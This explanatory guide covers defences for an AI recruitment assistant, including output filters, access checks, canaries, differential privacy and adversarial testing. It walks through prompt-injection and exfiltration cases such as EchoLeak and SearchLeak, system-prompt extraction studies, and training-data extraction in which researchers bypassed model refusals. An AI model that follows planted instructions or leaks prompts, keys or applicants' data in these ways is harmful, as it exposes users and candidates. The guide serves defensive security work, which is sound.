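For some kinds of alteration, voting can provide a mathematical guarantee, called a certificate. The best-known method is randomised smoothing, which Talluri credits to Cohen and colleagues. For an image, the software adds random noise with standard deviation σ to many copies. If the leading answer wins with a probability of at least *p*, where *p* is above one half, then no alteration smaller than *R* can change the majority answer:

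*R* = σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and *p* = 0.8, *R* is about 0.21. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker would reach that limit by changing one value in one pixel by about a fifth of its range.

Counting votes can certify that a limited change to a text won't change a model's answer. Suppose that software splits a document into 11 pieces, a model judges each piece separately, and the majority answer wins by nine votes to two. Altering three pieces can change at most three votes, so the answer would still win by at least six to five, whether or not the pieces are independent. Altering a fourth piece could reverse the answer. This method suits questions with evidence throughout the document. It detects injections poorly, because the votes from ten clean pieces would outnumber the vote from the one that contains the instruction.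 An injection detector should raise an alert if any piece looks suspicious.

A robustness certificate guarantees that a detector's output for one input will stay the same under one kind of alteration, up to a maximum size. A certificate that covers changes to three characters does not cover an inserted paragraph. The certificate also does not show that the output is correct. If the detector has missed an injection, the certificate guarantees that it will also miss any version altered within the certified limit.

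Randomised smoothing estimates *p* from a sample, so its guarantee holds only at a stated level of confidence. The software that produces certificates can also be wrong. Talluri reports that the SoundnessBench test suite revealed bugs in three established programs for verifying neural networks.

### Training on altered examples

In adversarial training, developers generate altered inputs, label them with the correct answers and add them to the training data. The model then learns to rely less on the details that the alterations exploit. Google lists adversarial training among Gemini's protections, alongside separate detectors and safeguards outside the model. An employer that uses another company's model usually can't retrain it, but a software company can train its own injection detector this way.

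The method takes a lot of computing power, and OWASP warns that it may not generalise to new kinds of attack. Tests have also tended to overstate how well it works. In 2020, Croce and Hein retested more than 50 defended image models with a stronger set of attacks. Robustness was lower than first reported in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points. A 2025 study by Li and colleagues, included in Talluri's review, found that TRADES, a well-established training method, can produce misleading scores under certain settings. The cause is gradient masking, in which training hides the signals that a standard test attack relies on, so the attack fails even though the model is still vulnerable.

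Language models have the same problem. Talluri cites work by Geisler and colleagues in which a better attack raised the success rate against a defended model from 2% to 50%.

An average over several kinds of attack can be misleading too. Talluri's own tests of leading image models found a gap of 23.5 percentage points between average robustness and robustness against the most damaging kind of alteration. An applicant needs only one kind of attack to work, so an employer comparing detectors should ask for the worst result as well as the average.

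## Detecting disclosure of prompts, documents and user data

An attack that gets past every check on incoming text still has to get the data out through a reply, a web link, the address of an image or a tool call. Software can inspect all of these. Checking outgoing text is easier in one respect than checking incoming text, because an employer knows what its secrets are but can't list every way of asking for them.

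### What the context can give away

The recruitment assistant's context can hold four kinds of protected material: the system prompt, which may contain the scoring criteria; retrieved documents, such as résumés and interview notes; other users' data, such as a colleague's earlier conversations with the assistant; and secrets, such as passwords and the key that gives software access to the candidate database. The employer may have to report a leaked file as a data breach. A leaked key is worse, because a stranger could use it to search the database without going through the assistant.

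An employer should expect the system prompt to leak. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, sent published extraction queries to 1,200 applications on six commercial platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store. Of these, 1,064 disclosed their system prompts. About 52% of the developers whose prompts leaked had told the model not to reveal them.

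All the leaked prompts revealed how the application worked, and 4.7% also contained text from private documents, 2.9% the developer's personal details, and 1.6% secrets such as keys. The secrets came from only about 17 applications, but one was a popular travel planner whose prompt contained the key to a paid mapping service. A commercial recruitment product may be better built than the average application on these platforms, but its supplier can't rely on instructing the model not to reveal its prompt.

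### Keeping secrets out and checking access rights

A model can't disclose a secret it never received. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) recommends moving sensitive operations into separate services that the model calls as tools. The assistant's model would call a search tool, and ordinary software would then add the database key to the request. If software also computes the ranking, the scoring weights don't need to be in the prompt either. The prompt should contain only text that the employer could tolerate seeing published.

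Documents are harder to keep out, because the assistant needs them to answer questions. If the application searches with an account that can read everything, only the model stands between a recruiter and a restricted file. *Architecting secure Generative AI applications*, a post by a Microsoft security specialist, recommends using the user's own identity to reach sensitive data, so that a malicious user gains nothing new. For the recruitment assistant, this would work as follows:

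1. The software identifies the recruiter from the login, never from anything in the conversation.
2. It limits the search to files that this recruiter may open.
3. Only passages from those files enter the context.

The software should check a recruiter's access rights at every search, because the recruiter may have changed teams since the software indexed the files. Saved answers and session notes need the same check, since a summary of a restricted file can be as sensitive as the file.

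These checks stop a recruiter from using the model to read a file they aren't allowed to see. They do much less against a planted instruction, because it runs with the recruiter's access rights, so the employer still needs to limit each search to the open vacancy. Microsoft also lets customers label sensitive files and stop its Copilot assistant from summarising them (Microsoft, 2025), which would suit background checks.

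### What each check at the exit can catch

The checks in this table either compare outgoing material with the context or control where that material can go. Detecting text that the model memorised during training requires other methods.

| Check | What it catches | What rewording or translation lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Keys, and passages copied word for word | Almost all prose |
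| Fuzzy match | Copies with small changes, and much rewording | Most translations |
| Marker string | Copies that include the marker | Any version that omits it |
| Decoy record | Searches and messages that involve the decoy | Little, if its name or number stays the same |
| Personal-data recogniser | Email addresses, phone numbers, many names | Descriptions of a person that contain no such detail |
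| Destination check | Anything bound for an unapproved address | Nothing, because the wording is irrelevant |

Exact matching suits keys because a key works only if every character is right. For prose, the software can look for runs of words that the reply shares with the protected text. Jawad and Brunel (2025), in *PSM*, found that a filter on five-word overlaps performed competitively against exact copying but markedly worse against paraphrase and translation.

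*Black-Box Skill Stealing Attack from Proprietary LLM Agents* (2026) measured how much information survives such changes. It targeted "skills", instruction files that developers install in agents. Models disclosed one of these files in Chinese translation in some tests and in reworded English in others. With each method, no reply contained the complete original text in 11 of the 12 settings. Yet a judge model estimated that the translations disclosed 91% to 96% of the content and the reworded versions 85% to 95%.

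Fuzzy matching would have detected much of the rewording. On a measure of how many words two texts share in the same order, the reworded versions scored 58% to 79% and the translations 17% to 23%. Comparing meanings did not solve the problem of translation. An embedding model, which turns a text into numbers meant to represent its meaning, gave a similarity of 90% or more for rewording but 28% to 39% for translation. An employer that receives applications in several languages should therefore translate each reply into the language of the protected text before comparing them, or test an embedding model on its own language pairs.

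A judge model can also compare the reply with the protected text. The same study tested a filter that combined a judge with word matching, and the average leakage score for direct requests fell from 0.91 to 0.05 out of 1. The filter flagged none of the replies to 120 harmless requests, although the true false-positive rate could still be about 2.5%. The leakage result overstates the filter's effectiveness, because the study used the same judge's scores to decide what to block and to measure how much had leaked. For translated replies, the published results show that the filter blocked nothing, even though the judge's average scores were far above the blocking threshold. These figures are inconsistent, so the study doesn't establish how well a judge handles translation.

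*PromptKeeper* (2024) uses a statistical test to detect prompt leaks. It averages the logarithms of the token probabilities in a reply, as perplexity does, and tests whether the average is more typical of replies that leak the prompt or of replies written without it. The operator chooses the error rate, and the application replaces a flagged reply with one generated from a dummy prompt.

Yang and colleagues tested PromptKeeper, their own defence, on three small open models. On two of them it reduced leakage to about 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 5.3 to 6.4 for defences written into the prompt. On the third it scored 5.9, little better than those defences. Ordinary replies also got worse, scoring 4.0 to 5.6 out of 10 for quality, against 6.0 to 7.6. Harmless answers to open-ended questions vary so much that many look like leaks. Recruiters ask open-ended questions too, so an employer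 would probably have the same difficulty.

### Markers, decoys and personal data

A marker string, often called a canary, is a random code that the defender plants in protected text and uses nowhere else. If it appears in a reply, the text has almost certainly leaked. Using a different marker in each document also shows which one leaked. Long documents need several markers, since an attacker may obtain only part of the text. A reply without a marker may still contain leaked text, because a paraphrase will usually drop the marker.

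A decoy is a complete false record, such as an invented job candidate whom no recruiter has reason to look up. OWASP lists access to such decoys as a sign that agents may be colluding, but decoys also work for monitoring a single assistant. If the assistant tries to email the decoy's details, it has probably collected files in bulk. The employer has to keep the decoy out of real shortlists and prevent legitimate bulk jobs, such as backups, from triggering the alarm.

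Personal-data recognisers search for patterns such as phone numbers and identity numbers, and many use a small model to pick out names. They can find data that nobody listed in advance. In recruitment they also flag details that the recruiter should receive, such as the phone number of a candidate they asked about. The software therefore has to compare each detail with the candidates the recruiter asked about, and hold the reply only if the detail belongs to someone else. It would still miss a sentence that contains no name or number, such as one saying that an applicant took a year off for cancer treatment.

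### Leaks spread over several replies

An attacker can extract a prompt in fragments, using questions that each look harmless. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes AdvGuard, a detector that checks a user's questions for this pattern. It links each question to the most similar earlier one in the session, and a small neural network then classifies the linked questions as an extraction attempt or an ordinary conversation. AdvGuard caught 91% to 100% of attacks and wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of harmless questions.

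AdvGuard checks only what users type, so it can detect a hostile user but not instructions planted in a document such as a résumé. It is also designed for an attacker who asks all the questions in one session from one account. General injection detectors are a poor substitute. In tests by Yang and colleagues, DataSentinel caught only 38% of the extraction queries, since many of them look like ordinary questions and contain no instruction to replace the model's task.

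### Links, images and messages

A destination check tests only where outgoing text would go, whatever its content. Microsoft describes four routes out of an application: images, links, tool calls and covert channels. In a covert channel, an outsider learns something from whether the assistant uses a tool. Software can reliably block unapproved images and links, but covert channels are much harder to block.

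The usual method is an allowlist of approved domains, which fails if an approved domain can pass data on. Willison's *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* collects many examples. The email service Superhuman allowed images from a Google domain that also hosts forms, and anyone who creates a form can read what it receives. Salesforce's list included a domain whose registration had expired, so researchers bought it. Salesforce corrected the list and then stopped its agent from producing links to untrusted sites.

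A stricter rule allows only approved complete addresses. Anthropic's Claude may fetch a page only if the user typed its exact address or a search returned it, so the model can't leak private data by building it into an address. Until July 2026, Claude could also follow links on pages it had already fetched. Anthropic removed this exception after a researcher showed that it could leak a user's name and employer. Amazon stopped making links clickable in its Q Business assistant, according to *Trust No AI* (2024).

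Messages that seem to stay inside the company need the same care. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its user without approval, and Willison reported in May 2026 that images in those emails could leak data when the user opened them. If an employer lets the recruitment assistant send recruiters a daily summary, the summary should be in plain text.

### The test of nine defences

In April 2026, Deep and colleagues compared nine configurations using more than 20,000 attacks. They put three made-up secrets in a system prompt for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with its safety filters switched off. A second system tried to extract the secrets and revised its ten attacks each round based on the replies. The output filter was ordinary software that blocked any reply containing a piece of the system prompt.

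The table shows when each defence first allowed a severe leak, meaning a score of at least 0.9 out of 1. A reply containing all three secrets scores 0.9.

| Configuration | Round of first severe leak |
|---|---|
| No defence | 9 |
| Filtering of users' messages | 39 |
| Rules against disclosure in the prompt | 49 |
| Tags around users' messages | 84 |
| System prompt declared to outrank the user | 247 |
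| Rules at both ends of the prompt | 277 |
| All defences except the output filter | None in 500, but 23 minor leaks |
| Output filter alone | None in 500 |
| All defences together | None in 500 |

Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The output filter, alone or combined with the others, let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. The paper gives that total but also describes six runs of 5,000, which would make 30,000. Combining the other defences without the filter still helped, and the worst leak then scored 0.1. That is too low to include a secret, since each secret counts for 0.3.

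With the built-in safety settings on but no added defence, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 disclosed all three secrets within 10 rounds, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so within 300.

The filter works because it only compares each reply with a short list of known values, so an argument that persuades the model has no effect on it. But Deep and colleagues also used text matching to decide whether a leak had occurred, so a reply that encoded a secret or reworded the instructions could have passed the filter and gone uncounted. The count of zero leaks therefore means only that no recognisable copy got out. The researchers acknowledge this limit. Some of them work for Swept AI, which sells security testing.

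That result is still valuable for a database key, because a key has one correct form and the software can add a check for its common encodings. Confidential prose is harder to check for because the same information can be expressed in many ways. If the system prompt tells the assistant to prefer candidates from two named competitors, a reply can reveal the rule in any language, or by answering "yes" to a well-chosen question. A filter strict enough to block every such reply would also stop the assistant from explaining its recommendations.

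The same summary of a candidate's file can be a proper answer for one recruiter and a breach for another, so the text alone doesn't show whether a breach has occurred. The software has to identify the user, and it can check whether that user may see the file more reliably when it retrieves the file than after the model has rewritten it.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2025

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their email, files and chats. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could steal this material by sending an employee one email. If Copilot retrieved that email while answering a later question, its reply could send private data to the attacker without the employee clicking anything. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes four safeguards that failed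 to stop the attack.

| Safeguard | Purpose | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | Keep planted instructions away from the model | It did not recognise the email as an attack |
| Removal of links and images | Keep outside addresses out of replies | It recognised only some ways of writing them |
| Content security policy | Let the browser load images only from approved domains | An approved Microsoft service could fetch outside addresses itself |
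| Source references | Show the employee which documents Copilot used | The reply did not mention the email |

Microsoft fixed the problem on its own servers in May 2025, before public disclosure on 11 June, and reported no known attacks on customers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

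*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Copilot now strips incoming external content of embedded images and the kind of link used in the attack. Microsoft also reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using external messages in some contexts. Both changes work even if the classifier misses an attack.

Ravia of Aim Security wrote that, as far as the team knew, no administrator's setting would have prevented the attack, but the company's *EchoLeak* page says that organisations can label sensitive data or tell Copilot to ignore external email. Ignoring external email would be a strong defence for an office assistant, but the recruitment assistant has to read outsiders' résumés.

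### SearchLeak, 2026

Microsoft wrote in July 2025 that when it fixes a reported flaw, it also looks for variants. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a similar flaw, in which a single click on a link to Microsoft's own site could make Copilot search an employee's email and files and send what it found to an attacker. The Next Web reports that Microsoft registered the flaw on 4 June 2026 and rated it critical.

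Two safeguards meant to stop data from leaving failed. Copilot turned dangerous formatting in its replies into harmless text, but only once a reply was complete. The browser displayed the reply as it arrived, so by then it had already requested the image that carried the data. The content security policy should have blocked that request, but it allowed requests to Bing, and Bing's servers then fetched the attacker's address. EchoLeak had exposed the same kind of gap, an approved service that contacts other sites on request.

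Copilot searched with the employee's full access rights, so the attacker could reach whatever the employee could. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw on its servers. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* mentions no reports of real attacks and advises administrators to reassess who can read what. Varonis recommends cleaning replies when they are displayed and reviewing allowlists for any domain that fetches user-supplied URLs.

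The recruitment assistant could avoid the timing problem by holding each reply until every check has finished, although recruiters would wait longer for the first words. Its supplier should also log outgoing requests and share the log with the employer. In ShadowLeak, a demonstration against ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, the stolen data left from the provider's servers, so a customer monitoring only its own computers and network could have missed the theft.

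## Detecting and preventing extraction of training data

Access checks and exit filters protect what an application puts in the context, but they can't restrict access to a file that the model memorised during training. If the software company fine-tuned the recruitment assistant's model on past job applications, any recruiter who can query the assistant may be able to extract those applicants' details from the model.

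### Memorisation, extraction and membership

A model has memorised a passage if its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, store that passage in some form. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) points out that only memorised text can be extracted, but some memorised text cannot be.

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two tests for memorisation. Text is discoverably memorised if the model completes it correctly when given its true beginning. It is extractably memorised if an attacker without access to the training data can make the model produce it. The first test usually finds more memorised text, but only someone who has the training data can run it. A dishonest recruiter who knows an applicant's name and the layout of the application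 form falls between the two cases, because they already have much of the true beginning.

A match with training data has to be long enough to rule out coincidence, and the usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) had a model continue 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 newer ones that were not in it. With 10-token continuations, the model completed 7.5% of the training passages exactly, but also about 1.8% of the new ones. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%.

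A phone number is much shorter than 50 tokens, so a tester needs the same kind of comparison, here between past applicants and people outside the training data. If the model gives correct numbers only for the applicants, it has memorised those numbers.

Attackers use membership inference to infer whether a record was in the training data, often from how well the model predicts it, but the attack doesn't recover text. In recruitment, revealing even this can be harmful, because someone's current employer could learn that they applied for a job elsewhere. Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, found that even strong attacks on general models had an AUROC below 0.7 in practical settings (guessing would score 0.5). Fine-tuned models can be more vulnerable. In *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026), an attack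 on a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B identified 12.4% of the training records at a false-positive rate of 1%.

### What researchers have extracted

The first large study, *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), examined GPT-2 and confirmed about 600 memorised sequences by hand. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) then showed that models reproduce more of their training data when they are larger, when the data is repeated more often, and when the tester supplies more text.

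Nasr and colleagues automated the matching. They had nine open models generate a billion tokens each, and between 0.16% and 1.4% of the output was memorised text. They also recovered more than 10,000 training examples from ChatGPT for about $200, although it had seemed to memorise almost nothing when tested with earlier methods.

Some later commercial models can reproduce most of a book. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to extract 13 books from four models in August and September 2025. They recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused until the researchers bypassed their safeguards. Most of the other attempts on copyrighted books recovered 10% or less.

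The evidence of memorisation is strong because the researchers counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words, and the method failed on a novel published after the models were trained. However, the settings differed between models, so the percentages can't be used to rank the models. All four companies have also released newer models since then.

Another 2026 paper, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, reported that fine-tuned models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. Cooper considers that measurement invalid because it counts matches of only five words, collected from about 100 times as much generated text as the book contains, and has no control on unseen text. Cooper worked on the study with Ahmed and so has a stake in its stricter method, but the Wikipedia results support the objection. Cooper accepts the paper's longest matches, of hundreds of consecutive words, as genuine extraction.

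A model may also have memorised far more than an attacker could realistically extract. Cooper and colleagues estimate that Llama 3.1 70B memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but that an attacker could extract only 12.3% of the book word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage.

These results are a poor guide to what a general model would reveal about an ordinary job applicant, because famous books appear in many more places online than most résumés do.

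### A model fine-tuned on personal data

In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) studied a case closer to the recruitment assistant. They fine-tuned four small models on data that included 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each appearing between one and 50 times. They gave each model the text that came just before an address or number and counted how often the model supplied it.

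With ten copies in the data, Gemma 2 disclosed 88% of the values and Llama 3.2 disclosed 64%. Gemma 3 disclosed almost none at ten copies but 62% at 50. Someone who has applied for ten vacancies could easily appear ten times in a recruitment dataset, and a staffing agency's phone number could appear on hundreds of résumés.

The fourth model, VaultGemma, was originally trained with a mathematical privacy guarantee, but it still disclosed 46% of the values at 50 copies. The guarantee covers only the data Google used, so a company that fine-tunes the model has to protect its own data separately.

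These rates may be lower for the recruitment assistant, because Noor and colleagues also trained their models to pick out personal details, which a ranking model would not need to do. Their models had only one to two billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

### Who can do what

Only the company that trained a general model can change how it was trained. The application's operator controls access to the application and any fine-tuning it does itself. The software company in the example is the operator, but it can also take the developer's measures for the applications it adds by fine-tuning.

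| Measure | Who can take it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Remove duplicates | Whoever trains or fine-tunes the model | A model can still memorise text that occurs once |
| Train with differential privacy | Whoever trains or fine-tunes the model | The model performs worse |
| Filter replies against the training data | Whoever holds that data | Reworded text gets through |
| Control what goes into fine-tuning | The operator | It has no effect on the original training |
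| Limit query rates | The operator | One query may be enough |
| Watch for bulk or repetitive queries | The operator | Honest recruiters also work in bulk |

### Removing duplicates

Noor and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 on the same 50 values, varying the number of copies. The model disclosed none of the values when each appeared once, 36% at five copies and 90% at ten, so repetition caused most of the leakage. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) likewise attributes most memorisation in datasets with many repeats to duplication, so a company can find many of the risky records before training.

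Near-duplicates need to be removed as well as identical copies. *Merlin* (2026), summarising earlier research, reports that near-duplicates add about 80% as much to memorisation as exact duplicates. An applicant's résumés from 2023 and 2025 would be near-duplicates, so the software company should keep only one record per person.

The evidence on whether deduplicating very large datasets reduces memorisation is mixed. *Merlin* cites a study in which removing repeated passages cut word-for-word memorisation about tenfold. But when Nasr and colleagues compared two versions of the Pythia model, the version trained on deduplicated data produced slightly more memorised text (0.60% of its output, against 0.55%), possibly because removing duplicate documents leaves passages that recur across different documents.

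### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. Let *D* and *D′* be two datasets that differ by one record, and *M* the training process. For every set *S* of possible results:

P(*M*(*D*) is in *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(*M*(*D′*) is in *S*) + δ

In differential privacy, a smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger privacy. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) describes δ (delta) as a small probability that the guarantee fails. To provide the guarantee, developers usually cap the influence of each example at every training step and then add random noise. Capping without adding noise is unreliable. Noor and colleagues found that it increased disclosure at 50 copies from 62% to 83% with Gemma 3.

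The definition leads directly to a limit on membership inference, which *That which we call private* (2019) gives as:

detection rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

If ε is 2, δ is negligible and an attacker accepts a false-positive rate of 0.1%, no attack can identify more than about 0.74% (e² × 0.1%) of the people in the training data. If the recruitment model was trained on 10,000 applications, that is at most about 74 applicants on average.

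The limit weakens quickly as ε rises. At the same false-positive rate, it is 14.8% for ε = 5, and there is practically no limit for ε = 8. Real attacks may succeed far less often than the formula allows. Noor and colleagues extracted none of the values in 9,600 attempts on models trained with ε = 5, and membership inference was close to guessing even at ε = 8. But those results apply only to the attacks they tried, whereas a low ε also protects against attacks not yet invented.

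Differential privacy is less effective at preventing extraction when the secret is easy to guess. Che, Xu and Yuan (2026) proved in *Memorization Is Not Extraction* that, for small probabilities and negligible δ, an attacker's chance of extracting a secret is at most e^ε times the chance of guessing it without the model. When ε is 2, an attacker with 1,000 guesses at a seven-digit phone number has a 0.01% chance without the model and at most a 0.074% chance with it. If the secret is which of ten equally likely salary bands an applicant was in, a single guess has a 10% chance without the model and at most a 74% chance with it.

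A buyer should also ask what counts as one record. VaultGemma's guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens and treats repeated sequences as separate records. If a recruitment model guarantees ε = 2 for each application, someone who applied five times has much weaker protection, closer to ε = 10. The software company should therefore treat everything from one applicant as a single record. NIST's guide to judging such claims is *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025).

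The main drawback of differentially private training is lower model quality. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-billion-parameter model trained from scratch with ε of at most 2, at the time the largest open model trained this way. The team detected no memorisation in about a million samples of its training data. But the model answered only 11% of the questions in TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, compared with 40% for the ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size. On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, it scored 39%, compared with 61% for Gemma 3. The Google team considers VaultGemma about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier. Some of the gap with Gemma 3 may be due to VaultGemma's use of the older Gemma 2 recipe.

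Using differential privacy only for fine-tuning also reduces accuracy. In experiments by Noor and colleagues, accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another fell from 87% to 74% for Gemma 2 and from 79% to 47% for Llama 3.2. A ranking model that lost as much accuracy could treat many applicants unfairly, so the software company should first test how much protection it gets from removing personal details and duplicates.

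### Filtering replies against the training data

A developer can index its training data and block any reply that shares a long run of words with it. However, *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) reports that many failed attempts to extract a passage produce a near-exact copy, which a filter for exact matches would let through. When Cooper and colleagues allowed up to five token changes, the share of *The Da Vinci Code* that could realistically be extracted rose from 12.3% to 18.7%.

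A filter that looks for 50-token matches would also miss a phone number. The software company could instead check replies against a list of past applicants' contact details, and allow any detail that also appears in the documents retrieved for that recruiter. The message that replaces a blocked reply should look like an ordinary refusal, because mentioning training data would confirm that the person's record was in it.

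### Canary tests

A canary test measures memorisation before a model goes into use. The markers that reveal leaks from the context sit in live documents, whereas these canaries go into the training data. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, introduced the method:

1. Choose a format, such as "The random number is" followed by nine digits.
2. Fill it with random digits and add the sentence to the training data a set number of times.
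3. Train the model in the usual way.
4. Rank all the possible versions of the sentence by how likely the model considers them, and find the planted one.

The result is called exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of possible canaries) − log₂(rank of the planted canary)

There are a billion possible nine-digit numbers. If the planted one ranks first, its exposure is about 30, the maximum. If it ranks in the middle, the exposure is 1, which is typical of a number the model never saw. Each extra point halves the number of guesses an attacker would need.

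Google used the test on Smart Compose, which suggests text as people write emails. Even a canary planted 10,000 times among billions of sequences reached an exposure of only about 10, too low for the researchers to extract it. The risk is higher with small datasets, and a translation model trained on 100,000 sentence pairs fully memorised a canary planted four times.

Testers rarely rank a canary against every possible alternative. *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (2026), for example, compares each canary with 256 alternatives. Ranking alone can then show an exposure of at most 8 (log₂ 256), so testers have to estimate anything higher from the distribution of scores.

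For the recruitment model, the software company could invent several hundred applicants with random phone numbers and include some in the training data once and others five, ten or 20 times. It should try to extract the numbers as well as measure their exposure, because in the study by Noor and colleagues exposure only moderately predicted which values the model would disclose (an AUROC of 0.69).

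An employer should also be wary of a supplier that offers only statistical scores. Che and colleagues built a model that passed the standard audits but disclosed a planted secret verbatim in response to a single prompt. Building it required deliberate control of the training, so such a model is unlikely to arise by accident.

### What the operator can do

The most effective step is to keep personal details out of the fine-tuning data. A model doesn't need names, phone numbers or addresses to learn which experience suits a job. Removing these details does not make the data anonymous, because attackers can sometimes work them out from the surrounding text, as *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) notes.

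*Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) recommends treating any model fine-tuned on sensitive data as a possible source of leaks. The model can't apply access rights to what it has memorised. If the software company trained one model on several employers' applications, a recruiter at one employer might extract the details of people who applied to another. The company should train a separate model for each employer, or leave personal data out.

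Rate limits help most when a model discloses something only occasionally. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 0.1%, an attacker has a 63% chance of success in 1,000 attempts but only 5% in 50. For the same reason, testing each question once can underestimate the risk, as *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) found. But Noor and colleagues needed only one query for each value that a model had memorised well. In that case, a limit of 100 queries a day would only spread the theft of 10,000 applicants' numbers over 100 days, or fewer if the attacker had several accounts.

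Monitoring could catch the attacker during those 100 days. Ahmed and colleagues sent Claude 480 requests to continue the first Harry Potter book and sent Gemini 171, and usually met no obstacle. Such a series of near-identical requests is easy to recognise. But a recruiter who asks the same question about 60 candidates for one vacancy produces a similar pattern, so monitoring for the recruitment assistant should check for repeated questions about people with no current application.

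The operator can also compare the contact details in each reply with those in the context. If a phone number appears in the reply but not in the context, the model has either memorised it or made it up, and either way the recruiter shouldn't receive it. This check needs no access to the training data, so it also works with a model that the operator bought.

### Why prevention is stronger than detection at run time

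Run-time checks do nothing against someone who has obtained a copy of the model, as the EDPB notes. They can also miss extraction within the application, because a successful attempt can look like an ordinary question and a short answer. If the model reveals that an applicant left their last job after a dispute, for example, the answer contains no phone number for a filter to match and may share no wording with the training data.

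Memorised text is also hard to remove from a model. Filters only hide it. Che and colleagues cite studies in which a little further training on related material led models to reproduce text they had supposedly unlearned. The reliable remedy is to retrain the model without the record, which is expensive if applicants regularly ask for deletion.

The software company has to rely on run-time checks and whatever the developer did to prevent extraction from a general model that it bought. It can protect its own data more simply by not fine-tuning on job applications and having the assistant retrieve them from the database when a recruiter needs them. The database can enforce access rights and delete a file on request.

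## Testing whether the defences hold

By this point the recruitment assistant may have limits on its tools, a detector at intake and a filter on its replies. The software company has to attack the assistant to find out how often someone can get past all these defences together.

### The procedure

1. Define a successful attack for each kind of harm, in terms that software can check.
2. Fix what the attacker knows, what they can do and how many attempts they get.
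3. Set the pass mark.
4. Run known attacks.
5. Run adaptive attacks, which testers revise in response to how the defences behave.
6. Measure how much the defences disrupt ordinary work.
7. Repeat the test after each change of model, prompt or tool.

To simulate a ranking attack, testers can put the same résumé into the same pool of candidates with and without a planted instruction, running each version several times because rankings vary by chance. The attack succeeds if the instruction reliably moves the résumé up. To check for disclosure, testers can add decoy candidates to the database and have software search every reply, draft and outgoing request for the decoys' details.

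An attack can succeed even when the assistant completes the user's task, so testers should not treat a completed task as evidence that the attack failed. In one test in *BrowseSafe++*, the benchmark of injected web pages, 194 attacks made an agent change something it should not have. The agent also completed the user's task in 182 of those cases, so the user might have noticed nothing.

An applicant normally sees only the job advertisement and never learns their rank, which makes it hard to improve an attack. But someone could open a trial account with the software company and practise there. The company should therefore test the assistant once with an applicant's knowledge and once with testers who know every defence and see every result. The second test will produce worse figures. Anthropic describes its own such tests as deliberately permissive, because real attackers rarely know the target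 so well and risk detection with each attempt. The second test is still worth running because a defence that passes it doesn't depend on secrecy.

Setting the pass mark before testing stops the company from choosing one that fits the results. Article 9 of the EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to test them against metrics and thresholds defined in advance. The testing clause of the draft standard prEN 18282 covers acceptance criteria.

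### Why fixed lists mislead

Known attacks are easy to rerun and quickly reveal when a defence has stopped working. But they are a poor measure of security, because developers can train models and detectors on the same published lists of attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) states that the company's latest models have already saturated the commonly used robustness tests, so their scores are too close to perfect to be informative.

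In jailbreak tests by the Italian research institute AI4I (2026), fixed templates succeeded at most 0.2% of the time in about 50,000 attempts against each model. Nearly all the confirmed jailbreaks came from adaptive attacks, which another model had revised after a refusal, usually only once or twice. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested published defences against both prompt injection and jailbreaks, and found that most failed against adaptive attackers.

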